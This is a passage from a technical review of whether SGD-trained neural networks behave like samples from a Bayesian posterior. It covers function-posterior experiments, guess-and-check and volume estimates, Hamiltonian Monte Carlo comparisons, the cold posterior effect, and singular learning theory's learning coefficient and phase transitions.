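The 913 shared functions also provide fewer than 913 independent pieces of evidence. Under both methods, whether one test image is misclassified is almost independent of whether another is, so a function's probability is close to a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. If SGD and the posterior agree on which few images are hard, they will also agree on hundreds of combinations of errors. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement on individual images helps explain the correlation between function probabilities.

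The Gaussian process is another weak point, because the networks in the experiments have finite width, and Monte Carlo estimates for finite networks have shown larger differences from SGD. Cross-entropy loss, the log loss used for most classifiers, required a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities. To correct for this, the estimates were rescaled by a factor of 3.59 for the digit network and 115,000 for the LSTM. The rescaling leaves relative probabilities unchanged, but the absolute values for the LSTM with this loss are therefore not an independent check.

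One experiment avoids the wide-network Gaussian process approximation. For the small network with seven binary inputs, Mingard and colleagues drew ten billion random weight settings and kept those that fitted 32 of the 128 possible inputs. The frequencies with which SGD found different functions again correlated with the functions' posterior probabilities and had similar magnitudes. With cross-entropy loss, however, SGD found the most probable function about twice as often as the posterior predicted. The experiment supports the claim, although only for a toy problem with simple target functions.

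### The unmeasured tail

The study doesn't measure how often SGD reaches any particular function whose posterior probability is far below one in a million. The authors estimated the posterior for such functions by flipping test labels at random and computing the probability of each resulting function, and found that it fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors grew. But the training runs never reached those functions, and the authors "can only conjecture" that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way.

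If a function never appears in a million runs, we can be 95% confident that SGD finds it in fewer than three runs per million. The average posterior probability of a compatible function is about 10⁻³⁰, so SGD could find such a function more than 10²⁴ times as often as its posterior probability implies without the experiment detecting it. Counting arguments about rare, unwanted behaviour depend on this low-probability part of the distribution.

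The match may already deteriorate within the measured range. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended at functions absent from the posterior sample. The standard Good–Turing estimate puts the total probability of everything missing from a sample at about the fraction of draws whose function appeared only once. At most about 1,300 posterior draws can meet that condition, one for each of the 913 shared functions plus the 400 or so draws outside them. The missing functions therefore have a combined posterior probability of roughly 0.13% or less, yet SGD found some of them in 2.3% of runs, at least 17 times as often. This calculation isn't in the paper, and part of the excess may come from error in the Gaussian-process approximation. Still, it suggests that a good match on common functions shouldn't be extrapolated to rare ones.

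### Guess-and-check

The simplest exact posterior sampler draws random weights until it finds a network that fits every training example. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) calls this guess-and-check and uses it to argue for the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solutions that generalize well occupy far more of the low-loss region than solutions that don't, so almost any method that reaches a low loss should generalize.

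Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check and other gradient-free methods matched SGD's test accuracy when training data were scarce. Guess-and-check takes much more computation as the training set grows. Random labeling fits 16 two-class images once in 65,536 tries on average, and each extra image doubles the expected number of tries. A network with a simplicity bias needs fewer tries on real data, but Chiang and colleagues still limited guess-and-check to tasks of about this size. For training sets of 100 to 1,000 images, they used other gradient-free searches, which don't necessarily sample from the posterior.

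Peleg and Hein (2024) showed in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the match between SGD and guess-and-check depended on an unusual choice of starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks from each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

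Large starting weights produce large outputs, so by the time the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are already tiny. SGD then nearly stops, leaving some images only just on the right side of the boundary. Guess-and-check is unaffected because, in these networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number rescales the outputs without changing which class the network predicts. The two sets of starting weights therefore give the same prior and posterior over classifiers, yet SGD's error fell from 16.4% to 3.7% with the smaller ones. At least for very small training sets, this refutes the claim that the posterior alone determines what SGD finds.

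Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but width had little effect on random networks that fitted the data, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth hurt generalization similarly for both methods, which suggests the architecture is responsible. Depth doesn't always hurt, however. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, random weights that fit the data generalize better as depth increases.

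*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarizes a theoretical argument by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) for why guess-and-check can generalize. If a random network computes the true function with probability p, guess-and-check needs about 1/p tries at most, so it effectively chooses from about 1/p candidates. The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a textbook bound gives about 1,400 examples for an error below 5% with 95% confidence, even though the search could take 2¹⁰⁰ tries. The argument shows that posterior samples generalize when the target is simple enough, but not that SGD produces such samples.

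### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm because guess-and-check can handle only a few dozen images. The algorithm is a random walk through the weights that becomes less likely to return to accuracy levels it has already visited often. The penalties needed to even out the visits give the relative volume at each level. The networks had weights of +1 or −1 and were trained on up to 600 images in ten classes. Some runs took about three weeks. The table gives test accuracy for their base network on MNIST digits. The "random" column is the accuracy at which the volume of perfectly fitting networks peaks.

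| Training images | Random | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead over random networks shrinks from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7, and most of the other comparisons show a similar decline. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias dominates as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and often found that volume was greatest at test performance equal to or better than SGD's. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, earlier found high test accuracy in the largest-volume solutions of a small network trained to separate points on spirals.

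However, the gap in percentage points shrinks partly because all the accuracies are rising towards 100%. On the digits, full-batch gradient descent made 58% as many mistakes as random networks at 30 images and 46% as many at 600, so its relative advantage grew. For the same network on pictures of clothing, the relative advantage shrank along with the percentage-point gap. Similar average accuracies also don't show that two methods find the same functions at the same rates, which the function-posterior claim requires.

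A preference for large volumes can also produce poor predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that training on a small dataset finds the minima with the largest volume in that dataset's loss surface, and treats them as counterexamples to the idea that flat minima generalize well. A posterior sampler would do the same, since with little data it follows its prior even when the prior favours the wrong function.

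*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) extends the comparison to networks with attention layers, trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, as on a clock). It compares high-volume solutions, sampled with methods from statistical physics, to networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. After both groups had memorized new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks had dropped to about 75%. AdamW had evidently found weights unlike the typical high-volume ones, even where the networks generalized well on the original task. This counts against the weight-posterior claim for AdamW but leaves the function-posterior claim open, because weights that respond differently to further training can still compute the same function beforehand.

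### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the region around a network's trained weights in which its behaviour stays nearly constant. They move away from the trained weights in random directions until the average KL divergence from the original predictions exceeds 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). From these distances they calculate the probability that randomly initialized weights would fall in this region, without having to sample weights until some do. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

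The volume is hard to estimate because almost all of it lies along a few long directions. In 1,000 dimensions, a direction 1% longer than another contributes about 21,000 times as much volume. Random directions usually miss the longest ones, so the simple estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose use information that Adam already stores to sample flatter directions more often, which raises the estimates considerably. They say it's still unclear how close the results are to the true volume.

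Comparisons between networks matched the predictions of the volume hypothesis. One image classifier of 3.4 million parameters was trained normally, and another, "poisoned" classifier was also trained to get a set of held-out images wrong. The poisoned classifier generalized worse and ended up with a smaller volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, but this reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the two classifiers' performance on held-out images began to diverge sharply. Volume also fell during the training of Pythia 31M, as expected if a network becomes more complex as it learns.

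These results show that networks that generalize poorly can have a small volume, but not that training finds networks at a rate proportional to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version of the hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is "likely false" for real networks. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each basin with probability proportional to its low-loss volume, while the weights within a basin follow some other distribution. Their estimates can't settle this, because a local volume leaves out distant weights that compute the same function, and errors of even a few orders of magnitude would make the estimated odds between two solutions unreliable.

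Scherlis and Belrose also propose, as future work, measuring the tail directly by estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. Comparing it with the behaviour's posterior probability would test the function-posterior claim even for solutions too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs.

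## How SGD solutions differ from true neural network posteriors

Mingard and colleagues mostly used a Gaussian process to approximate a real network's posterior. Other researchers have sampled the posteriors of finite networks directly, in one case using over 100,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The networks they sampled behave differently from networks trained with SGD, particularly on unfamiliar inputs.

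### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a version of SGLD with momentum to sample the posteriors of two networks. One was ResNet-20, which classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes and 50,000 training images. The other classified film reviews as positive or negative. For ResNet-20, they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through the training images and saved the weights each time the step size had fallen to nearly zero, which gave 27 networks. Averaging these networks' predictions approximates the posterior predictive.

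Wenzel and colleagues gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. They applied the temperature T to both the prior and the likelihood, so their tempered posterior is proportional to e^(−C/T), where C is the total penalized loss.

At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than a single SGD network's, which classified 92.2% of the test photographs correctly. They improved markedly below about T = 0.1 and still beat the SGD network at T = 0.0001. For film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect. It is awkward for Bayesians because a sampler at T = 0.0001 treats each training example as if it had occurred 10,000 times.

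Lowering the temperature moves each sampled network closer to the minimum of the loss. If C is quadratic in d directions, its value at a sample is on average dT/2 above the minimum. With 10,000 such directions and 50,000 examples, this gap is 0.1 nats per example at T = 1 and 0.001 at T = 0.01. SGD with a falling learning rate also ends close to a minimum, so in this respect it resembles sampling at a low temperature.

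The comparison with SGD is imperfect because the image baseline penalized large weights at least 100 times as strongly as the prior implies, and the film-review baseline used the best test score from any training pass. But neither choice affects the comparison between temperatures.

Wenzel and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed with a more exact method and T = 1 worked best, as theory requires. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. Sampling hadn't moved the network away from a good region of weights either, since switching back to SGD after 500 passes of sampling restored the original accuracy. They found more reason to suspect the prior. A typical network drawn from it assigned most photographs to the same few classes regardless of content, and no choice of variance fixed this.

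### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at scale

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface. In each round, HMC gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the point it reaches. The acceptance rule corrects for the error from taking finite steps. HMC computes every gradient from the full training set, which eliminates batch noise.

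In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a version of ResNet-20 using 512 specialized processors. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations over 40,960 photographs. Running three separate chains produced 720 usable samples and took over 60 million passes through the data, whereas training one network with SGD took 500 passes.

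They checked convergence by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The chains agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 but clearly disagreed on some individual weights. HMC therefore provides a credible reference for the network's predictions but not for its weights.

The table compares HMC with SGD, SGLD and a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of 50 separately trained SGD networks. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation measures the difference between their predicted probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the HMC row, both figures compare one chain with the other two.

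| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC average | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| SGLD average | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

At T = 1, the HMC average beat the single SGD network by 6 percentage points, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had found that the posterior average did worse. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the highest accuracy of the temperatures Izmailov and colleagues tried.

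### Why cooling helps

Much of the disagreement comes from data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images. Wenzel and colleagues used it on the photographs, but Izmailov and colleagues did not. When they reran the earlier code with augmentation, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without augmentation, the same change reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%.

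With data augmentation, the network trains on many versions of each photograph, but each photograph counts only once in the likelihood. If a mirrored copy were as informative as a new photograph, each original should count twice, which is equivalent to tempering the likelihood at T = 0.5. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect is largely an artifact of augmentation.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of the three factors in its title can produce the cold posterior effect on its own. Curation means keeping only examples with clear labels. Suppose three annotators label each image independently, and the dataset's creators keep it only if all three agree. If a label has probability p, all three choose it with probability p³, so each surviving label should count three times, as it would at T = 1/3. According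 to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect.

The evidence on priors is also mixed. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) notes that better priors reduce the cold posterior effect in some experiments but not in others. It argues that all these cases involve underfitting, because a colder posterior can predict better only if the posterior at T = 1 fits the data too loosely. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) examines whether a prior favouring confident predictions could replace a low temperature. The dispute has narrowed, but the underfitting account doesn't identify the cause in a particular network.

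The samplers' accuracy is also in doubt. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing proofs of convergence for SGLD assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and that even simple linear networks with two or more layers violate these limits. For example, the loss x⁴/4 has gradient x³, so steps of 0.01 times the gradient take the weight from 20 to −60 and then to 2,100. HMC's acceptance rule guards against such jumps, but it can't guarantee that a chain of practical length visits every important region. Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with HMC only on networks with ten hidden units per layer.

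### One sample or an average

Most of HMC's advantage over a single SGD network on clean images comes from averaging. The deep ensemble gained about 5 of the 6 percentage points by averaging SGD networks. A single exact posterior sample would usually also do worse than the posterior average, so this gap is weak evidence about whether SGD samples the posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing one SGD network with one posterior sample, drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), for a small network trained on handwritten digits. The two had similar accuracy on clean digits, but with strong noise added to the test images, the SGD network's accuracy was near 60% and the HMC sample's was around 20%. At temperature T = 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD. They attribute the difference to the higher training loss of samples at T = 1.

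Mingard and colleagues, by contrast, found that posterior samples made slightly fewer errors than SGD-trained networks. But they tested on clean digits, and their posterior excluded every function that made a training error, whereas a log-loss posterior at T = 1 gives such functions some weight.

If SGD found functions in proportion to their posterior probability, the average prediction of a large deep ensemble would approach the posterior predictive. The ensemble's total variation from HMC was 0.115, compared with 0.074 between HMC chains. This suggests a real but moderate difference, although some of it may come from using only 50 networks and from tuning SGD's penalty separately. The ensemble was about as close to HMC as SGLD, a purpose-built sampler, was. As with the coin forecasts, identical averages wouldn't prove that the underlying distributions match.

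### Averaging on unfamiliar inputs

HMC's advantage disappeared on corrupted images, where the deep ensemble was 6 percentage points more accurate. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means the inputs come from a different distribution than in training, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the posterior average reached 44% accuracy and an SGD network reached 69%.

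Their explanation starts with the corner pixels of the handwritten-digit images, which are black, with value zero, throughout the training set. The network multiplies the weights attached to these pixels by zero, so the training data carry no information about those weights, and their posterior equals their prior.

Suppose 100 such pixels feed into one hidden unit through weights with standard deviation 0.1. A corruption that sets all of these pixels to 1 adds a random amount with standard deviation √100 × 0.1 = 1 to the unit's input. In the best-fitting network with a penalty on large weights, these weights are zero, so the corruption adds nothing. Averaging over the posterior cancels the disturbance in linear regression, where the average prediction equals the best fit's, but generally not in neural networks, because they are nonlinear.

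The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation, such as two pixels that always have equal values. The data then leave one combination of weights undetermined. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation with a prior that gives such combinations very low variance. The prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. Some gaps remained under other corruptions, so the explanation is well supported but incomplete.

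It also helps explain why cooling worked on the noisy digits. Tempering the prior scales unused weights by √T, so at T = 0.001 they are about 32 times smaller. Tempering only the likelihood would leave them unchanged.

Without a weight penalty, SGD leaves unused weights, such as those on the black pixels, where they started because their gradient is zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that unpenalized SGD was still robust with the usual small starting weights, but that larger ones made it less robust to most corruptions. If the starting weights were drawn from HMC's prior, unpenalized SGD would leave those on the black pixels with exactly their posterior distribution. Part of the measured difference between SGD and HMC therefore comes from the mismatch between SGD's starting weights and HMC's prior.

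### What the optimizer contributes

The choice of optimizer can determine whether training samples a posterior, even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (3, 1) and target 10. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example exactly. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 1) and stops at the weights (3, 1). Adam rescales the gradient so that both weights change equally, and it stops at (2.5, 2.5). For the new input (1, 3), gradient descent's solution predicts 6 and Adam's predicts 10.

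The starting weights can also be drawn at random from a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Gradient descent then changes only the component along (3, 1) and keeps the rest of the draw. Over many runs, its predictions for the new input have mean 6 and standard deviation 2.5, exactly as in the posterior. Adam's predictions have mean 10 and standard deviation 2.8. Gradient descent therefore samples exactly from the posterior here, even without gradient noise, but Adam doesn't. Newer optimizers that multiply the gradient by a full matrix would move the weights in other directions. In a real network, the gradient's direction also changes as the network learns, so even plain gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to sample from the posterior.

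The learning rate η also limits which minima gradient descent can settle at, but it doesn't affect the posterior. On a parabola with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows if h is above 2/η. At η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at a minimum with curvature 16 but not at one with curvature 25. If the two are otherwise identical, the sharper minimum has √(16/25) = 0.8 times the evidence of the other, so a posterior sampler would visit it 80% as often. Halving the learning rate makes both minima stable.

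Training with log loss also keeps changing a classifier after it labels every training example correctly. An example's margin measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. At a large margin m, the example's gradient is proportional to about e^(−m), so an example at margin 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one at margin 20. In a linear classifier whose classes can be separated perfectly, gradient descent therefore slowly turns the boundary towards the one that maximizes the smallest margin, whereas a posterior spreads its weight over many boundaries that fit well.

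Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce, not only for speed. How much the choice of optimizer matters depends on the task. On corrupted digits, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found SGD, Adam and Adadelta about equally robust in convolutional networks, while SGD was more robust to some corruptions in fully connected networks.

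### Training in a single pass

Large language models are typically trained on most of their text about once, so their weights are hard to describe as samples from an equilibrium distribution. On a fixed dataset, the posterior stays the same while repeated passes bring SGD closer to its equilibrium distribution. In single-pass training, each step adds new data, so the posterior keeps narrowing while the weights are still moving.

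A single weight with a quadratic loss illustrates the consequence. Suppose the weight has prior variance σ², and SGD takes t steps with learning rate η and batches of B examples, for n = Bt examples in total. The data outweigh the prior if the curvature h is above 1/(Btσ²), but the effect of SGD's starting point fades only if h is above about 1/(ηt). If h is between these limits, the data already determine where the weight should be, but SGD hasn't moved it there yet.

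With B = 1,000, σ² = 0.01, η = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the range runs from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Training for ten times as many steps on ten times as much data divides both limits by ten, so the upper one is still 100 times the lower one. If the dataset were fixed, only the upper limit, which is SGD's, would fall, and it would eventually drop below the other. These figures don't transfer directly to language models, because Adam moves faster in flat directions and engineers vary the learning rate. But they show why longer training need not bring the weights closer to equilibrium when the data grow at the same rate.

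Single-pass training may still be connected to Bayesian prediction in another way. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, summarizes a November 2024 talk in which Laurence Aitchison argued that maximizing likelihood is equivalent to Bayesian model averaging if the network sees each example only once. Each example is then new when the network predicts it, so overfitting isn't a concern. This argument is about what the training objective rewards, not how the final weights vary between runs, and it is weaker when training repeats examples. Aitchison suggested that explicitly Bayesian methods are easier to apply in fine-tuning.

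### Which claims these differences affect

The cold posterior effect is not evidence against the weight-posterior claim or the function-posterior claim, because a posterior can predict poorly due to its prior or likelihood whether or not SGD samples from it. The accuracy gap between one SGD network and a posterior average doesn't support or undermine either claim.

SGD reaches low training loss and does not equilibrate in single-pass training. Both are evidence against the claim that it samples from the weight posterior at T = 1. Unused weights are also evidence against it if a penalty or small starting weights make them smaller than the prior implies.

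Those unused weights affect the network's function only on inputs unlike the training data. SGD could therefore differ from the function posterior on those inputs while matching it on ordinary test images, as it roughly did in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. The noisy-digit experiment is evidence of such a difference, at least for the prior that Izmailov and colleagues used at T = 1.

Differences between optimizers count against both claims as exact statements about training in general, since the posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer.

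The usual argument that SGD samples functions from the posterior assumes that the weights reach equilibrium, so it does not apply to large language models trained in a single pass over their data. The claim could still be true, since weights far from equilibrium could compute functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Testing it directly would require a reference posterior, but HMC would take too much computation to provide one, because even a small image classifier takes 60 million passes through its data.

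## What singular learning theory assumes about the posterior

Mathematicians can prove some things about a large network's posterior even though nobody can sample all of it. Singular learning theory, founded by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes which regions of weights a posterior concentrates in as the training set grows. Its theorems are about Bayesian learners, but researchers also use its central quantity, the learning coefficient, to examine SGD-trained networks without assuming that SGD behaves like a posterior. Some also use the theory to predict what SGD will learn and in what order, a use that depends on that assumption.

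### Why networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters alters the predicted probabilities to first order. The best fit is then a single point at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. A singular model violates at least one of these two conditions.

Both conditions can fail in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input x by a weight b and then by a weight a, so its output is abx. If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to a²b². Every point with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly, so the best-fitting weights form two lines that cross at the origin. At a = 0 and b = 0.5, a small change in b doesn't affect the output, because the network then multiplies by zero.

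Large networks have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which allows the corresponding row of the previous matrix to take any values. The classical formulas fail here because they divide by the curvature in each direction, and some curvatures are zero.

### The learning coefficient

Let K(w) be the expected log loss of weights w minus the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of drawing weights with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume behaves like

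V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A lower λ means that near-optimal weights remain plentiful as the standard gets stricter.

The table compares three losses, with each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Loss | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | V(0.000001) | λ | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
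| w² | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

Adding a second weight to an ordinary bowl raises the exponent from 1/2 to 1. For a²b², the exponent stays at 1/2, but the crossing at the origin adds a logarithmic factor. The exact share for a²b² is √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so the share in the last row shrinks more slowly than the share in the first.

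A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. The coefficient depends on the data as well as the network. If the correct output of the two-weight network were x/2, the perfect weights would lie on the smooth curve ab = 1/2. Then λ would still be 1/2, but the logarithm would disappear.

### Watanabe's theorems

The free energy of a Bayesian learner is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the whole training set, averaged over the prior:

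F = −ln ∫ p(X₁ | w) · … · p(Xₙ | w) · φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior. Watanabe proved that for large n

F = nSₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded random term,

where Sₙ is the average log loss of the true distribution on the sample. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) ln n, the classical charge for having d parameters.

A second theorem gives the expected excess log loss of the posterior predictive on new data as λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 training examples, the excess is about 0.005 nats per prediction.

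The two results are consistent because the free energy equals the total log loss of a Bayesian who predicts the examples one at a time and updates after each. If the loss on the k-th prediction exceeds the minimum by about λ/k, the total excess over n examples is about λ ln n.

Levine states the theorems for independent examples from a fixed distribution and a fixed network, with n going to infinity, under these conditions:

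- Some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.
- The weights lie in a bounded, closed region, and the prior is smooth and positive throughout it.
- The function K is real-analytic, the strong form of smoothness that Larsson also assumes.
- Near the optimal weights, the log-likelihood ratio between truth and model has a variance no larger than a constant times its mean.

Real networks may not meet several of these conditions. Activation functions with a kink, such as the common ReLU, can violate the smoothness condition. The λ/n result also applies to an average over the posterior, whereas SGD produces one network. In a regular model, a single posterior sample has an expected excess loss of about d/n, twice that of the posterior average.

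### How the posterior trades fit against degeneracy

The free-energy formula also applies to separate regions of weights, as long as each surrounds a suitable local minimum. A region with excess loss L and local coefficient λ has a free energy of about nL + λ ln n, ignoring constants and a part common to all regions. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Because nL grows much faster than λ ln n, a simple but inaccurate region can be the most probable when n is small, but a more accurate region must become more probable as n grows.

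Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.02 and λ = 5, while region B has no excess loss and λ = 50.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 55 | 345 | A |
| 10,000 | 246 | 461 | A |
| 22,550 | 501 | 501 | neither |
| 100,000 | 2,058 | 576 | B |

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the switch comes where n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that is 45/0.02 = 2,250, so n is about 22,550. The change is abrupt because posterior odds are exponential in the free energy. They go from about 8,000 to 1 for A five hundred examples before the switch to about 8,000 to 1 for B five hundred examples after it.

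B becomes the better predictor long before that. If the λ/n result holds within each region, a Bayesian confined to A has an expected excess loss of 0.02 + 5/n and one confined to B has 50/n, which are equal at n = 2,250. Between 2,250 and 22,550 examples, the posterior concentrates on A even though B would predict new data better, because the free energy still includes the large losses that B would have made on the early examples. Just before the switch, A's expected excess loss is about nine times B's.

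The constants can also move the switch. Each constrained direction adds 1/2 to λ, so B constrains about 90 more directions than A. If the loss is ten times as curved in each of those directions, B's free energy rises by 90 × ½ ln 10, or about 104, and the switch moves to roughly 28,200 examples.

The transition depends on the number of examples, not the number of training steps. With 10,000 examples, the posterior favours A by a factor of e²¹⁴, and further training on the same data doesn't change that. With 50,000, it favours B, even while an SGD run spends its first thousand steps in A. In single-pass training, examples and steps increase together, but the number of examples seen by a given step depends on the batch size. The 22,550th example arrives at step 226 with batches of 100 and at step 113 with batches of 200. No theorem implies that SGD should move from A to B at either step.

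### Measuring the landscape around a trained network

The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the volume definition to the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights, w*. To estimate it, researchers train a network in the usual way and then run SGLD from its weights. They raise the temperature of the likelihood to T = ln n and add a Gaussian pull towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*).

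With 50,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.01 nats gives an estimate of 46. In a more degenerate neighbourhood, the sampler can move further without raising the loss, so the estimate is lower.

This measurement doesn't require SGD to sample a posterior, because it describes the landscape around w* regardless of how training reached w*. But the proof that the estimate becomes unbiased for large n assumes that w* is a local minimum with no equally good but more degenerate point nearby, and that the samples are drawn correctly from a bounded neighbourhood. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the Gaussian pull departs from the theory because the pull has no sharp boundary.

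The convergence proofs for SGLD don't cover degenerate loss landscapes, so "From Global to Local: A Scalable Benchmark for Local Posterior Sampling" tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without any nonlinearity and have known learning coefficients. A version of SGLD with adaptive step sizes recovered the local geometry best, and the samplers extracted useful information from networks of up to about 100 million parameters. These results support the method well, but only for networks whose outputs are linear functions of their inputs.

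Local sampling can also help choose training data. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells formed a connected path from bottom to top. They sampled parameters around checkpoints and calculated how the average loss would respond to a change in the proportion of occupied cells. The results suggested that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. When they retrained the model on more of the sparse grids, it learned the rule faster. The calculation required an accurate description of the parameter space around each checkpoint, but it did not require training outcomes to follow the posterior distribution.

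### Two kinds of transition in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares the posterior's transitions with SGD's in the same network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In many of the network's plateau solutions, the tips of the arrows in use form a regular polygon, and any other arrows have length zero.

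A pentagon represents five inputs well but not the sixth. It has a higher loss than the hexagon (0.0687 versus 0.0482) but a lower λ (7 versus 8.5). The difference in λ comes from the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias, which are fixed in the hexagon but partly free in the pentagon.

The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. The model is small enough to check this by sampling the posterior. Chen and colleagues did so for ten datasets at each size and found the switch between 600 and 700 examples, which supports the theory.

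They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the predicted kinds of solution, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped. But they never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon has more posterior weight at that sample size. Runs that stop at a pentagon therefore aren't following the posterior. A high barrier between the two solutions could explain this, or the jump could be very improbable at each step.

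Chen and colleagues see "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. They propose a weaker Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which each transition that SGD makes has a counterpart in the posterior at some sample size. The posterior can also have transitions that SGD never makes, and the hypothesis doesn't predict when in training a transition will occur. They found likely counterparts for all but two of the observed transitions, and their analysis of those two was inconclusive.

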